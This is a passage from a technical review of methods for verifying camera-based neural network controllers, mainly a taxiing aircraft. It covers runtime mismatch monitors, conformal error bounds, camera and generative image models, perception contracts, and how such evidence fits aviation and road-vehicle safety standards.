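In *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) use real data to decide whether a controller developed in simulation is safe to deploy. Their test calculates an upper limit on a measure of unsafe behaviour, and the limit stays valid however often engineers check it as data arrive. The test needs more real data if the simulator is poor, but its guarantee is no weaker.

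### Detecting a mismatch during operation

A check before deployment cannot detect later changes. Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Monitoring*, compare a model's predictions with what the system does and continually update a range for how well the two agree. Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, test whether the real process still lies inside an interval model.

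The monitor keeps a score that starts at 1 and is meant to grow if the model is wrong. After each movement, it multiplies the score by a factor whose expected value is at most 1 under every probability the model allows. It raises an alarm if the score reaches 20. If the model is right, the chance of an alarm at any point in the run is at most 5%.

In the paper's example, the model puts the probability that an agent moves as intended between 0.65 and 0.85, but wind has raised it to 0.95. A bet that multiplies the wealth by 1.1 after an intended move and by 0.4 after a slip is fair, because its highest expected payoff is:

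0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995

With the wind, the logarithm of the wealth grows by about 0.045 per step on average, so the alarm comes after about ln(20) ÷ 0.045 ≈ 67 steps.

The real monitor is not given the best bet, so it spreads its wealth over 300 betting rules. It also combines evidence from different states, which helps because wind, like fog, affects many positions in the same way. In a line of 13 cells, a monitor that learned each cell separately took about 2,100 steps to raise the alarm, while one that used the agent's coordinates took about 350. Kurečka and colleagues tested 925 cases and compared the monitors on runs where an ideal monitor, given the true probabilities, had detected a mismatch. Their general-purpose version missed the mismatch in 5.0% of these runs, and the state-by-state monitor missed it in 21.5%.

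None of the cases involved a camera. A monitor of the vehicle's movements needs to observe its state, but a taxiing aircraft's state is available only through the network whose reliability is in question. The theory also allows the monitor to use imperfect observations, such as the network's estimates, if the model can predict them. Detection may still come too late, since the toy aircraft can reach the grass long before step 67. The absence of an alarm is also weak evidence of safety, because the 5% limit applies to false alarms and not to missed mismatches.

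### Guarantees that allow for a limited shift

Another group of methods assumes that the new environment differs from the old one by at most a known amount. A common measure of this difference is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the risk of an accident was at most 1% and the distribution of runs has shifted by at most 0.05 in total variation, the new risk is at most 6%.

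Many of these methods use conformal prediction, which records a predictor's errors on a set of calibration runs and takes a high quantile of them as the limit for the next error. To cover 80% of new runs, it uses roughly the 80th percentile. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) corrects for a shift by adding the total variation distance between the calibration and new distributions to the quantile level. A distance of 0.1 would raise the 80th percentile to the 90th.

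*Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to simulated aircraft and drones. In its F-16 example, the estimated shift was 0.142, and only the corrected method reached the intended 80% coverage. Lowering the drones' reference speed from 6 to 5.9 shifted the prediction errors by an estimated 0.172, so the method had to use about the 97th percentile.

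The correction stops working once the shift is as large as the allowed failure probability. With an allowed probability of 20%, a shift of 0.172 is just manageable. At 1%, the same shift makes the error limit infinite. For accidents that should happen once in a million runs, even a tiny total variation would make the guarantee useless. Zhao and colleagues also had to estimate the size of the shift from deployment data, which an operator at a new airport would not yet have.

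Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, reduce the shift before correcting for it. They assume that the vehicle can observe a quantity that describes the current conditions, such as road visibility or traffic density. A generative model produces synthetic data for the observed value, and conformal prediction uses these data to limit the prediction errors. A margin covers the remaining difference between synthetic and real data:

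*C*_rob = *C* + Δ(*r*)

*C* is the limit from the synthetic data, and Δ(*r*) is the margin for a distribution at most a distance *r* away. Unlike the separate bright and dark tables of Watson and colleagues, this approach can handle conditions that vary continuously. But someone still has to choose *r*, and the test simulated moving agents and used no camera images.

A new controller can also cause a shift by changing where the vehicle goes. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) limits how much each controller update may increase the model's error, so the guarantee still holds after each update. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) calculates a limit on the difference between the simulated and real vehicle's movements. This limit varies with the vehicle's state and holds with a stated confidence.

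Engineers can avoid assuming a maximum shift by treating environments as samples. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* builds interval models for many sampled environments and derives a guarantee for an unseen one from the same distribution. The number of environments limits this guarantee, no matter how many images engineers collect in each one. Even if engineers knew that a system was safe at 20 randomly chosen airports, they could conclude at 95% confidence only that it is unsafe at no more than 14% of airports. Lowering that figure to 1% would take about 300 airports, and the result would not apply to an Arctic airport if the sampled airports were all in southern Europe.

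## Verification with camera models and error bounds

Counts of a network's errors no longer apply when the images change. Two methods avoid such counts. One is to model the camera image, so that a computer can analyse the network's response to every image the model can produce. The other is to assume a bound on the estimation error, without modelling images, and prove that the vehicle is safe as long as the bound holds. Both produce proofs instead of measured frequencies, but someone still has to justify the camera model or the error bound.

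### From a point on the ground to a pixel

The simplest camera model is the pinhole camera, which treats the lens as a tiny hole that light passes through in straight lines. Take a point *X* metres to the right of the camera, *Y* metres below it and *Z* metres ahead. It appears in column *u* and row *v* of the image:

*u* = *f* × *X* ÷ *Z* + *w*/2

*v* = *f* × *Y* ÷ *Z* + *h*/2

Here *f* is the focal length in pixels, and *w* and *h* are the width and height of the image. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry, 2026) used a 640-by-480-pixel camera with an 8-millimetre lens and pixels 0.015 millimetres wide, so *f* is 8 ÷ 0.015, or about 533 pixels.

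Suppose this camera is on an aircraft, 3 metres above the ground and 2 metres to the right of the centre line. A point on the line 20 metres ahead has *X* = −2, *Y* = 3 and *Z* = 20:

*u* = 533 × (−2) ÷ 20 + 320 ≈ 267

*v* = 533 × 3 ÷ 20 + 240 ≈ 320

If the aircraft drifts another metre to the right, the point moves 27 pixels, to column 240. Turning the aircraft 2.9 degrees to the right moves the point by about the same amount, so one point is not enough to tell a drift from a turn. Adding a second point 100 metres ahead makes this possible, because the drift moves that point only 5 pixels and the turn moves it about 27.

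These equations hold in any weather, but they give only the position of each point in the image. The point's brightness depends on the light, the fog and the lens.

### Runway geometry as a neural network

In *NNLander-VeriF*, Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022) applied the pinhole model to an aircraft landing using a camera. The state is the aircraft's pitch, altitude, and position across and along the runway. The modelled image contains only the runway's two edges, and each pixel is either on or off.

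Their main idea was to rewrite the camera model as a neural network whose weights they set by hand. They could then join it to the network that controls the aircraft and analyse the combined network with existing verification tools. These tools work best on piecewise-linear networks, which cannot exactly represent the division by distance in the pinhole equations. They therefore described the aircraft's position by where the ends of a runway edge appear in the image. This makes the division part of the change of coordinates, and the rest of the camera model is piecewise linear.

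They next divided the possible states into small regions and used the aircraft's equations of motion to find the safe commands for each. Finally, they used a verification tool to check whether the joined network gives only safe commands throughout each region. A successful check covers every state in the region, including untested ones.

The model has no fog, shadows, tyre marks or other aircraft. A real camera would need extra software to turn its image into two clean lines, and the proof would not cover that software's errors.

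In 2023, Santa Cruz and Shoukry turned from checking a controller to certifying a network that estimates position. The 2026 study extends this to any flat object of known shape, such as a road sign or a set of runway markings. Its geometric generative model projects the corners of the object into the image and determines which pixels lie inside the outline. Santa Cruz and colleagues used the generated images to train an estimator with four convolutional and three dense layers. They then limited its error with this formula:

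maximum error ≤ (*δ* + *η*) × (*L*_image × *L*_net + 1) + *ε*

The team tests the estimator on a grid of camera positions and angles spaced *η* apart, and *ε* is the largest error it finds. *δ* is the largest distance between two camera positions that give the same image. *L*_image limits how fast the image changes as the camera moves, and *L*_net limits how fast the estimate changes with the image. Every position is close to a tested one, so if both limits are finite, its image and estimate must be similar to those at the tested position.

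For a road sign about 40 centimetres across, the largest error on 1.58 million grid positions was 375 millimetres, and the certified limit was 434 millimetres and 21.8 degrees. For a 30-centimetre model of runway markings, seen from 1.2 to 4 metres away, the limit was 2.03 metres and 31.5 degrees, which is too loose for steering. At the speeds the team measured, generating the grid images would take about an hour and a half for the sign and 50 hours for the runway. The trained estimator takes only a few milliseconds per image.

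The proof also has a gap. The team sets *L*_image to 1, but no finite value is correct, because an arbitrarily small movement can switch a pixel in a black-and-white image from black to white. The proof would instead need a limit on how many pixels can change between neighbouring grid positions.

The calculation requires *L*_net to be in millimetres per unit of image change, but the value given for the sign, 0.165, also cannot be in those units. Two black-and-white images of this size differ by at most √307,200, or 554 units, so the estimates could differ by at most 92 millimetres, yet the camera's distance from the sign varied by about a metre. The printed limits therefore need recalculating. The study's check on 500,000 positions could not reveal the problem, because the team drew those positions from the same grid it had used to find the largest error.

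Established geometric methods were usually more accurate on the sign. The best had a median error of 3.7 millimetres, compared with 57 for the certified network. But each failed to give a usable estimate for at least 14% of the test positions, whereas the network always gave one.

To allow for image noise, Santa Cruz and colleagues add a term for a maximum number of wrong pixels. These pixels can be anywhere, so the term covers damage along one edge of the sign as well as scattered noise. The team states that a large obstruction or an overall change in lighting can push the number of wrong pixels above the maximum, in which case the error limit no longer applies.

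### Interval images of a known scene

A street with buildings, trees and parked cars is more complex than the outline of a runway. In *Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, Habeeb, Deka and colleagues (2023) start from a complete 3D model of such a scene and divide the space into regions within which the camera records the same image, so the network needs to run only once per region. These regions can be tiny, because almost anywhere in the space a small movement changes at least one pixel.

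The same group's later work uses interval images, which give each pixel a lowest and a highest value. In the pinhole example, if the aircraft is anywhere from 2 to 3 metres right of the line, the point 20 metres ahead can appear in any column from 240 to 267. Suppose the tarmac has a brightness of 80 and the line, one pixel wide in that row, has a brightness of 200. Each of those 28 pixels then gets the interval from 80 to 200. A tool for checking neural networks calculates all the estimates that images within these intervals could produce.

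The result is reliable for that scene because the intervals contain every image the camera could record there. They also include many impossible images, because the line occupies only one of the 28 columns at a time but the intervals allow any combination of line and tarmac, giving 2²⁸ (about 268 million) patterns per row. If the network gives a wrong output for any of them, the proof fails. Dividing the positions into smaller regions narrows the intervals but requires more runs of the checking tool.

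Păsăreanu and colleagues point out that the 2023 method covers only one camera model and one environment condition. A 3D scene has fixed lighting, so a proof for noon does not apply at dusk. Engineers could widen the brightness intervals to allow for different light, but this would add still more impossible images.

Someone also has to build the 3D scene, which neural scene rendering can do from photographs. One form, Gaussian splatting, represents a place as many soft, coloured blobs that a computer can draw from any viewpoint. *Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) showed how to calculate the range of values each pixel can take in such a scene as the camera position varies. A scene built from photographs looks much more like the real place, but the photographs still determine its light and weather.

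### A generator in place of the camera

A generative network can learn from examples what the camera records, without a 3D model. For the taxiing task, Katz and colleagues trained a generator, which produces an image for a given position and heading, against a discriminator, which classifies images as real or generated. The generator also receives two latent variables, numbers that account for differences between images taken at the same position and heading.

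The network they verified is much smaller than Boeing's TaxiNet. Its input is a greyscale image of 8 by 16 pixels, or 128 numbers instead of 216,000. The team also trained a simpler copy of the generator, with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, because the verification tools could not handle the original. They joined this copy to the perception network. The combined network takes four numbers (position, heading and the two latent variables) and returns the estimates that set the steering angle.

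The team divided the state space into a 128 by 128 grid of cells. For each cell, they used a tool to find the smallest and largest steering angles over all positions, headings and latent values, then used the equations of motion to find every cell the aircraft could enter next. Repeating this at each time step produces the reachable set, which contains every state the aircraft could be in. For an aircraft starting anywhere on the 20-metre-wide runway and pointing within 10 degrees of the centreline, the reachable set shrank to a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and stayed there. The result was inconclusive for aircraft near the edge pointing outwards.

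The proof covers images from a generator trained on 10,000 simulator images of a single 200-metre stretch of runway. The generator's latent variables mainly represent changes along that stretch, such as whether a painted dash is in view. Katz and colleagues leave other weather and times of day to future work. The generator produced faulty images when the latent variables were near the ends of their range, from −1 to 1, so the team cut the range to ±0.8. The proof therefore excludes the images that 36% of the possible pairs of values would produce.

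To check the generator, the team measured how far each training image was from the most similar image the generator could produce. Using this measure, called recall, they found that an alternative generator could produce only some parts of the runway. But recall compares the generator only with images the team already has, so it cannot detect missing conditions, such as low sun or wet tarmac, if those images lack them too.

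### Larger images and tighter proofs

The reachable set in such a proof is always somewhat too large. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) identified two causes in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*. First, the earlier method combines every position in a cell with every steering angle found there, even if an aircraft on the right side of the cell would always steer left. Second, it rounds the result up to whole cells after each step, and the excess accumulates.

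They removed most of the excess by analysing the position and steering angle together and by rounding only after every second step. On the taxiing task, the final reachable set fell from 661 cells to 240.

They then applied the method to automatic braking, with generated images of 32 by 32 pixels and a controller that reads 20 images per second. They divided the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. When they rounded after every step, they could not prove any cell safe, even for an almost stationary car nearly 60 metres from the obstacle. The car moves so little between images that it usually stays in the same cell, but with rounding, the analysis allows it to enter the next cell at every step and eventually reach the obstacle. When they rounded only after every third step, they proved 2,669 cells safe and left 3,868 undecided.

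Reducing the controller's rate from 20 to 10 images per second cut the share of undecided cells from 38.7% to 7.4%. The slower controller was slightly less safe in simulation, but it was easier to analyse because the car moved further between steps. So the number of cells a method can prove safe is a poor way to compare two controllers.

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* resolved every cell that Cai and colleagues had left undecided in the 20-image version. Much of the improvement came from also working backwards from the collision to find the states that can lead to it. The table gives the cells in each category and the computing time in hours on a graphics processor (GPU-hours):

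| Study and images | Proved safe | Crash found | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues, grey | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| *Stochastic World Models*, same grey generator | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| *Stochastic World Models*, new colour generator | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

All but three of the undecided cells in the last row are ones that the researchers have yet to analyse.

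The complete result in the middle row applies to the grey generator, which imitates the camera poorly. On a common measure of structural similarity, where 1 means identical, its images scored 0.449 against frames from the driving simulator. The new colour generator scored 0.823 with fewer than 29,000 parameters and trained in about 30 seconds. Its latent variable is the height of the sun, so engineers can say which conditions a proof covers. The older generators' latent variables have no physical meaning, so engineers can't tell what weather a range from −0.01 to 0.01 represents.

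The colour system's images contain 3,072 numbers each, about a seventieth as many as a TaxiNet image. Its perception network is also small, with 98,000 parameters, and its distance estimates are off by 0.38 metres on average. A larger network from the original benchmark, with 1.73 million parameters, has an average error of only 0.17 metres. But it uses attention, which current tools analyse poorly, and 10 GPU-hours were enough to prove only 10 cells safe, compared with 120 cells for the small network. Engineers who want a proof may therefore have to accept a less accurate network.

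The researchers trained and tested their generator only on simulated images, and they note that no formal guarantee connects it to the camera it replaces.

### Proving safety from an error limit

Instead of modelling images, engineers can work out how large an error the vehicle tolerates. The controller that Katz and colleagues analysed gives a simple example. If *e_p* and *e_θ* are the errors in the estimates of the position *p* (in metres) and the heading *θ* (in degrees), the steering angle is:

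*φ* = −0.74 × (*p* + *e_p*) − 0.44 × (*θ* + *e_θ*)

If the errors stay constant, the aircraft settles on a straight path where the steering angle is zero:

*p* = −(*e_p* + 0.59 × *e_θ*)

A constant position error of 1 metre puts the aircraft 1 metre off the line, and a constant heading error of 1 degree puts it 0.59 metres off. Errors that vary over time can push it only about 1% further, because this controller barely overshoots. This calculation assumes small angles and steering that responds instantly.

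The aircraft then stays within 8 metres of the line if it starts there, pointing straight, and every image satisfies:

|*e_p* + 0.59 × *e_θ*| ≤ 7.9 metres

The same condition keeps the vehicle's heading within about 19 degrees, well inside the 35-degree limit. It is a perception contract, a bound on estimation errors strict enough to prove the whole system safe. The contract does not refer to pixels or weather, so it applies to any network and any lighting that keep the errors within the bound.

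TaxiNet would often break this contract. Its average heading error of 7.86 degrees already accounts for 4.7 of the 7.9 metres. The images that the run-time guard rejected had an average heading error of about 14.6 degrees. An error of that size exceeds the limit unless the position error offsets it. A single such image would hardly move the aircraft, but the proof no longer applies once any image breaks the contract.

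Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2022) developed an early version of this approach in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*. They replaced the network with a simple set of allowed estimates for each state, chosen so that the vehicle stays safe, and measured how often the real network's estimates fell within the set. They applied it to a lane-following car and a farm robot that follows crop rows. In *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-enabled Systems*, Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "perception contracts", developed a general theory of them, and used a program to learn them from a finite set of images.

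Showing that a network satisfies its contract is the difficult part, because testing it on a finite set of images can reveal a violation but cannot rule one out. Peper and colleagues also note that researchers had not examined what happens to these guarantees when the images differ from those used to build the model. A contract learned on a dry farm track may not hold in mud, even though the proof about the controller is still correct.

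### Generating the requirement for TaxiNet

When the controller has only a few commands, a program can generate the contract. Păsăreanu and colleagues did this for the taxiing system in their 2023 work on assumption generation. They looked for the weakest assumption that ensures safety, which rules out an estimate only if allowing it could lead to a failure. As many networks as possible can therefore satisfy the assumption.

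The five-band taxiway model shows how weak such an assumption can be. With correct estimates, the aircraft can recover from all 15 combinations of position and heading, so the assumption has to rule out only commands that cause an immediate failure:

| True heading | Far-left band | Three middle bands | Far-right band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | must turn right | must not turn left | must not turn left |
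| Straight | must not turn left | any command is safe | must not turn right |
| Right | must not turn right | must not turn right | must turn left |

Of the 225 pairs of a true state and an estimate, only 15 are fully correct, but 155 satisfy the assumption. When the aircraft points straight in any of the three middle bands, the assumption allows the network to give any estimate.

TaxiNet fails even this modest requirement. According to its measured error rates, when the aircraft is centred but pointing right, the network makes it turn further right about 9.5% of the time, which takes it past the heading limit. Watson and colleagues describe the general problem that contracts specify what a network must do but cannot measure how safe the system is when the network fails to do it.

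The assumption is still useful to developers, who can concentrate on the 70 dangerous pairs and ignore harmless errors. Engineers could also check the assumption during operation, but these rules refer to the aircraft's true state, so the check would need an independent source for that state, such as satellite positioning.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction can supply an error limit with a probability attached. It works in three steps:

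1. Record *n* runs with known true states, and give each run a score, such as its largest estimation error.
2. Sort the scores from smallest to largest.
3. Choose an accepted failure probability *α*, and take the score at position (*n* + 1) × (1 − *α*), rounded up, as the limit.

With 99 runs and an *α* of 5%, the limit is the 95th smallest score. If the next run comes from the same conditions as the earlier ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and 95 of those places are within the limit. The next run will therefore stay within the limit with probability at least 95%. This holds for any kind of network and any pattern of errors.

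For the taxiing controller, a suitable score is the largest value of |*e_p* + 0.59 × *e_θ*| during the run. If the 95th score is 6 metres, the next run satisfies the contract with probability at least 95%, and the aircraft leaves the taxiway with probability at most 5%. The images within a run can depend on each other in any way, because each run supplies only one score. A dirty lens that spoils a hundred images in a row therefore does not invalidate these bounds, as long as dirty lenses are as common in the recorded runs as in later operation.

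The 95% is an average over all the sets of 99 runs the engineers might have recorded. For nine in ten such sets, the true figure lies between about 91% and 98%. The method also needs many runs to certify that failures are rare. With *n* runs, the smallest *α* that gives a finite limit is 1 ÷ (*n* + 1), so a failure probability of one in a million would take 999,999 recorded runs.

Earlier methods for moving vehicles calculated a bound on the perception error for each time step. At any step, some vehicles may be in states where the network is inaccurate, so a time-based bound has to allow for large errors everywhere. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) instead calculates a bound for each region of the state space. A separate program then uses these bounds and the equations of motion to calculate the reachable set. In the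 mountain car task, this gave much smaller reachable sets than time-based bounds.

*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* chooses the regions with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies a set of candidate divisions and keeps the ones that give the tightest limits. More regions make the reachable set harder to compute, because when the vehicle could be in either of two regions, the program must follow both possibilities, and the number of possibilities can grow at every step. The method therefore merges some of them, which saves time but makes the reachable set larger.

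### When the assumption fails

All these proofs are conditional, and they differ in what they assume about the camera and the weather:

| Method | What it guarantees | What it assumes | If the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runway geometry | safe commands at every modelled position | a clean image of markings with known shapes | the proof no longer applies |
| Interval images | safety for every camera position in a region | a correct 3D scene with fixed light | the proof applies to a different scene |
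| Generated images | safety for every image the generator can produce | the generator covers all real images | real images may fall outside the proof |
| Perception contract | safety while every error stays within the limit | the network keeps to the limit | the risk is unknown, though it may be small |
| Conformal limit | safety with a chosen probability | later runs come from the same conditions | the stated probability may be wrong |

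An analysis that uses measured error probabilities also relies on the last assumption, but it can still estimate the risk when a network makes dangerous errors, whereas a contract-based proof would fail without giving a risk.

Operators also need to know when an assumption has failed. A geometric model makes such failures easier to detect because it predicts the image. Santa Cruz and colleagues compare the camera's image with the images their model can produce near the estimated position. If none is close enough, the system reports that the object is absent instead of using the estimate. Fog that hides part of a sign could trigger this report.

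The check works only for objects of known shape, and it can accept a wrong match if something else in the scene resembles the object. If the amount of clutter is limited, the method provably returns a list of possible positions that includes one close to the true position, though the list may contain more than one.

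## What a calculated probability can support in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular environment. Its main claim might be that a camera system can steer this type of aircraft at this airport with an acceptably low risk of leaving the taxiway. Engineers divide the main claim into smaller ones until they can support each with evidence. A probability from a closed-loop model can support one of these smaller claims only if certain conditions hold, and each condition needs its own evidence.

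### The full claim

With the measured TaxiNet error rates, an aircraft that starts in the centre exceeds the heading limit within two movements with probability 0.98%. Someone could report this as "the system is 99% safe". The full claim is much longer:

> Suppose the aircraft starts in the centre band, pointing straight, and moves exactly as the model specifies. Suppose also that its camera images are independent draws from the same mix of conditions as Boeing's 11,108 test images, that position and heading errors are independent, and that error rates are constant within each bin. Then, with 95% confidence, the probability that it turns more than 35 degrees from the line within two movements is between about 0.7% and 1.5%.

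The short version omits the starting position, the horizon and the type of failure. The same model gives a risk of about 18% when starting in the far-left band, and a 47% risk of either type of failure over 29 movements when starting in the centre. A reader could also mistake the 99% for a share of flights or for the confidence level.

In a safety case, engineers would have to support each condition separately:

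| Condition | Evidence that could support it |
|---|---|
| The aircraft moves as the model's rules prescribe | taxi runs with independently measured positions |
| It starts centred and straight | records of where pilots hand over control |
| The images resemble the test images | labelled images and weather records from the airport |
| Errors are independent from one image to the next | continuous recordings that show how long errors last |
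| The calculation is correct | a recalculation by a second team |

The recalculation matters even for published work, as the two swapped counts in the printed FACT code show.

### Average case and worst case

Păsăreanu and colleagues write that a probabilistic analysis is "best viewed as an 'average-case' analysis". The average covers all the images the aircraft might receive, in every kind of light and weather in the test set. If one run in 50 is foggy, and a system fails in half of all foggy runs but never in clear air, its average risk of failure is 1% per run. An airline could use that figure to estimate the number of failures in a year, but it would badly mislead a pilot deciding whether to use the system in fog.

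Păsăreanu and colleagues still consider the average useful because it shows whether the system is safe at least in the average case. If it is not, the system can be ruled out without a worst-case analysis. A system that is safe on average may still be unsafe in fog.

Many analyses combine the two approaches, so a safety case has to specify what each result averages over:

| Analysis | Averages over | Covers the worst case of |
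|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet Markov chain | images, light and weather | nothing |
| Bright and dark scenarios in any order | images within each light condition | the order of the conditions |
| Interval model of automatic braking | images at each distance | error rates within the intervals, positions within a bin |
| Proof with generated images | nothing | every image the generator can produce |

Researchers use "conservative" in different senses. Păsăreanu and colleagues apply it to their perception abstraction, which maps each true state to every possible estimate. But the abstraction gives zero probability to errors that never occurred in the test, so it can understate the risk. Cleaveland and colleagues call an analysis conservative only if its calculated range contains the true probability of safety. They point out that the TaxiNet intervals allow for sampling error but not for variation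 within a bin, and warn that the earlier object-detection model by Badithela and colleagues allows for neither, so it could lead engineers to approve an unsafe system.

Aviation regulators limit the average rate of dangerous failures in large passenger aircraft, but they also forbid designs in which any single failure could cause a catastrophe, however rare that failure is. An average failure rate therefore cannot show that a design meets the second rule.

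### From one manoeuvre to a flight hour

Aviation limits are rates per flight hour, whereas a closed-loop model gives the risk of one short manoeuvre. If *p* is a small risk per manoeuvre and *T* is the manoeuvre's length in seconds, then:

failures per hour of taxiing ≈ *p* × 3,600 ÷ *T*

This assumes that every manoeuvre starts from the same position and has the same risk. The assumption is optimistic for a taxiing aircraft, because reaching a waypoint does not return the aircraft to the centre line.

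Watson and colleagues provide a value for *p*. In their bright-light model, an aircraft that starts centred and straight fails within 40 movements with probability 0.9%. At 5 metres per second, 40 movements would last from about 44 to 128 seconds. Taking 90 seconds gives:

0.009 × 3,600 ÷ 90 = 0.36 failures per hour of taxiing

That is about one failure every 2.8 hours. Watson and colleagues conclude from their bright-light results that the network and controller "work well in well-lit conditions". Both work far better in bright light than in the dark, but no airline could accept this failure rate.

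Regulators average over the whole flight, including the time when the taxiing system is off. If a two-hour flight includes 15 minutes of taxiing, it has ten such manoeuvres:

10 × 0.009 ÷ 2 = 0.045 failures per flight hour

US and European guidance for large aeroplanes sets a limit for each level of severity. The last two columns apply these limits to the example:

| Severity | Limit per flight hour | Allowed risk per manoeuvre | Calculated risk exceeds it by a factor of |
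|---|---|---|---|
| Major: possible injuries, much smaller safety margins | 1 in 100,000 | 2 in a million | 4,500 |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | 2 in 100 million | 450,000 |
| Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | 2 in 10 billion | 45 million |

Rolling slowly onto grass would rarely be catastrophic, but rolling into the path of another aircraft could be. To choose the right row, engineers need to know what lies beyond the edge of the taxiway, but the model leaves this out, along with the pilot. A pilot who prevented 99% of these failures from causing harm would reduce each factor by 100, but the risk would still be 45 times the limit for major failures.

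A much better network might meet the catastrophic limit, but showing this with 95% confidence by test runs alone would take about 15 billion manoeuvres without a failure. The toy taxiway example suggests that testing the network on individual images could take far less data. If an accident requires two misreadings in a row and a manoeuvre has 30 images, the risk is about 29 × *r*², where *r* is the misreading rate. A rate of 2.6 in a million would then be low enough, and engineers could demonstrate that rate by testing about 1.1 million independent images without an error.

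The shortcut assumes that errors in successive images are independent. If one misreading in a thousand persists into the next image, the risk is about 380 times the limit. To show that the risk stays within the limit, engineers would have to observe what follows more than a million misreadings. Because misreadings are so rare, that would take over 400 billion images.

A confidence level of 95% is also weak support for such a strict limit. Suppose a regulator is 95% sure that the failure rate is one in a billion and assigns the other 5% to a rate of one in a million. The expected failure rate is then about 51 in a billion, almost all of it due to the 5% chance of the higher rate.

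Engineers usually reach very low failure rates by combining independent systems. The safety case may then need to show only modest reliability for the camera, along with evidence that the backup does not fail in the same conditions. Fog, for example, would impair a second camera but not satellite positioning.

### Aviation rules in late 2026

Established aviation practice has no obvious place for a neural network's error rate. Engineers calculate failure probabilities for hardware, which can break at random. They usually assign software a development assurance level instead of a failure probability. The levels run from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, down to E, and determine how strictly engineers must develop and check the software. These checks trace the software back to written requirements, but developers cannot fully describe a trained network's behaviour in written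 requirements.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed rules for AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. EASA wrote them in response to the EU's AI Act and expects them to maintain the current level of safety. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), the comment period closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to the comments as of September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

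The first proposal covers AI that assists people or cooperates with them. A taxiing system that steers under a pilot's oversight would probably fit EASA's Level 2, human-AI cooperation. One that steers with little or no human intervention would be Level 3, advanced automation, for which guidance is less developed. EASA (2026) added Level 3 to its technical guidance in Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper, released in June 2026 and open for comment until 12 August.

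In a September paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes the evidence it considers relevant. Developers should show that the system works safely within a declared operational domain (the conditions it is intended for), that their data are representative and correctly labelled, and that the network is robust. They should also link this evidence clearly to the aircraft's safety assessment.

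A closed-loop model could provide part of that link, because it converts a network's error rates into the risk of leaving the taxiway. EASA also asks whether validation covers abnormal and edge-case conditions. The model is weaker evidence on this question, since its confusion matrix may be based on few images of such conditions. The paper mentions neither formal verification nor probabilistic models, so developers would have to justify the method themselves.

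EASA has been interested in numerical evidence since at least 2020, when it and Daedalean, a company developing camera-based flight systems, were studying whether developers could give performance guarantees for neural networks. Every confusion matrix depends on the assumption that its data are complete and representative, and EASA's later research project, MLEAP, examined how to test this.

The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have not yet published their joint standard for aircraft systems that use machine learning, numbered ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE. Their committee slides from August 2025, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and example uses are due in June 2027.

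The US FAA's *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) addresses a learned system at the strictest assurance level. It uses "overarching properties", a general approach in which developers argue that they have defined the right behaviour, that the system carries it out, and that anything extra is harmless. A closed-loop calculation could support the claim that the system carries out the defined behaviour.

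Model checking can already be used in certifying conventional software. DO-333, a 2011 supplement to the main aviation software standard, allows formal methods if they never declare a false property true. A risk calculated from test images cannot meet that condition without qualification, because the estimated error rates may be wrong. ISO/IEC DTS 42119-3, a draft specification for testing AI systems in general, includes model checking among its formal verification techniques, but this does not mean that an aviation authority would accept a particular result.

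### Standards for road vehicles

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing in the car has broken, such as when a working camera misses a pedestrian against a low sun. Developers look for conditions that trigger such failures, reduce the risk from those they know, and gather evidence that the risk from unknown ones is acceptably low. A closed-loop model can help with known conditions. Once engineers have error rates for low sun, for example, they can calculate how often the car would fail to stop. The model cannot estimate the risk from conditions it leaves out.

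ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, deals specifically with AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue before agreeing a full standard. Developers must argue that the AI system is safe enough for its role in the vehicle, and must manage its training and test data as part of that argument. For a closed-loop analysis, the choice of images therefore needs as much justification as the calculation.

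UL 4600, a US standard whose third edition appeared in 2023, requires a safety case for the whole autonomous vehicle. It sets no numerical limit on risk and leaves the choice of methods to the developer. It also uses safety performance indicators, which measure whether the assumptions in the safety case still hold during operation. Developers could track the network's misreading rate in the dark as one of these indicators. If that rate rose above the interval used in the model, the calculated risk would no longer be valid.

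None of the three standards requires a probabilistic model of the control loop. A developer could include one, but an assessor would still have to decide whether its assumptions are justified.

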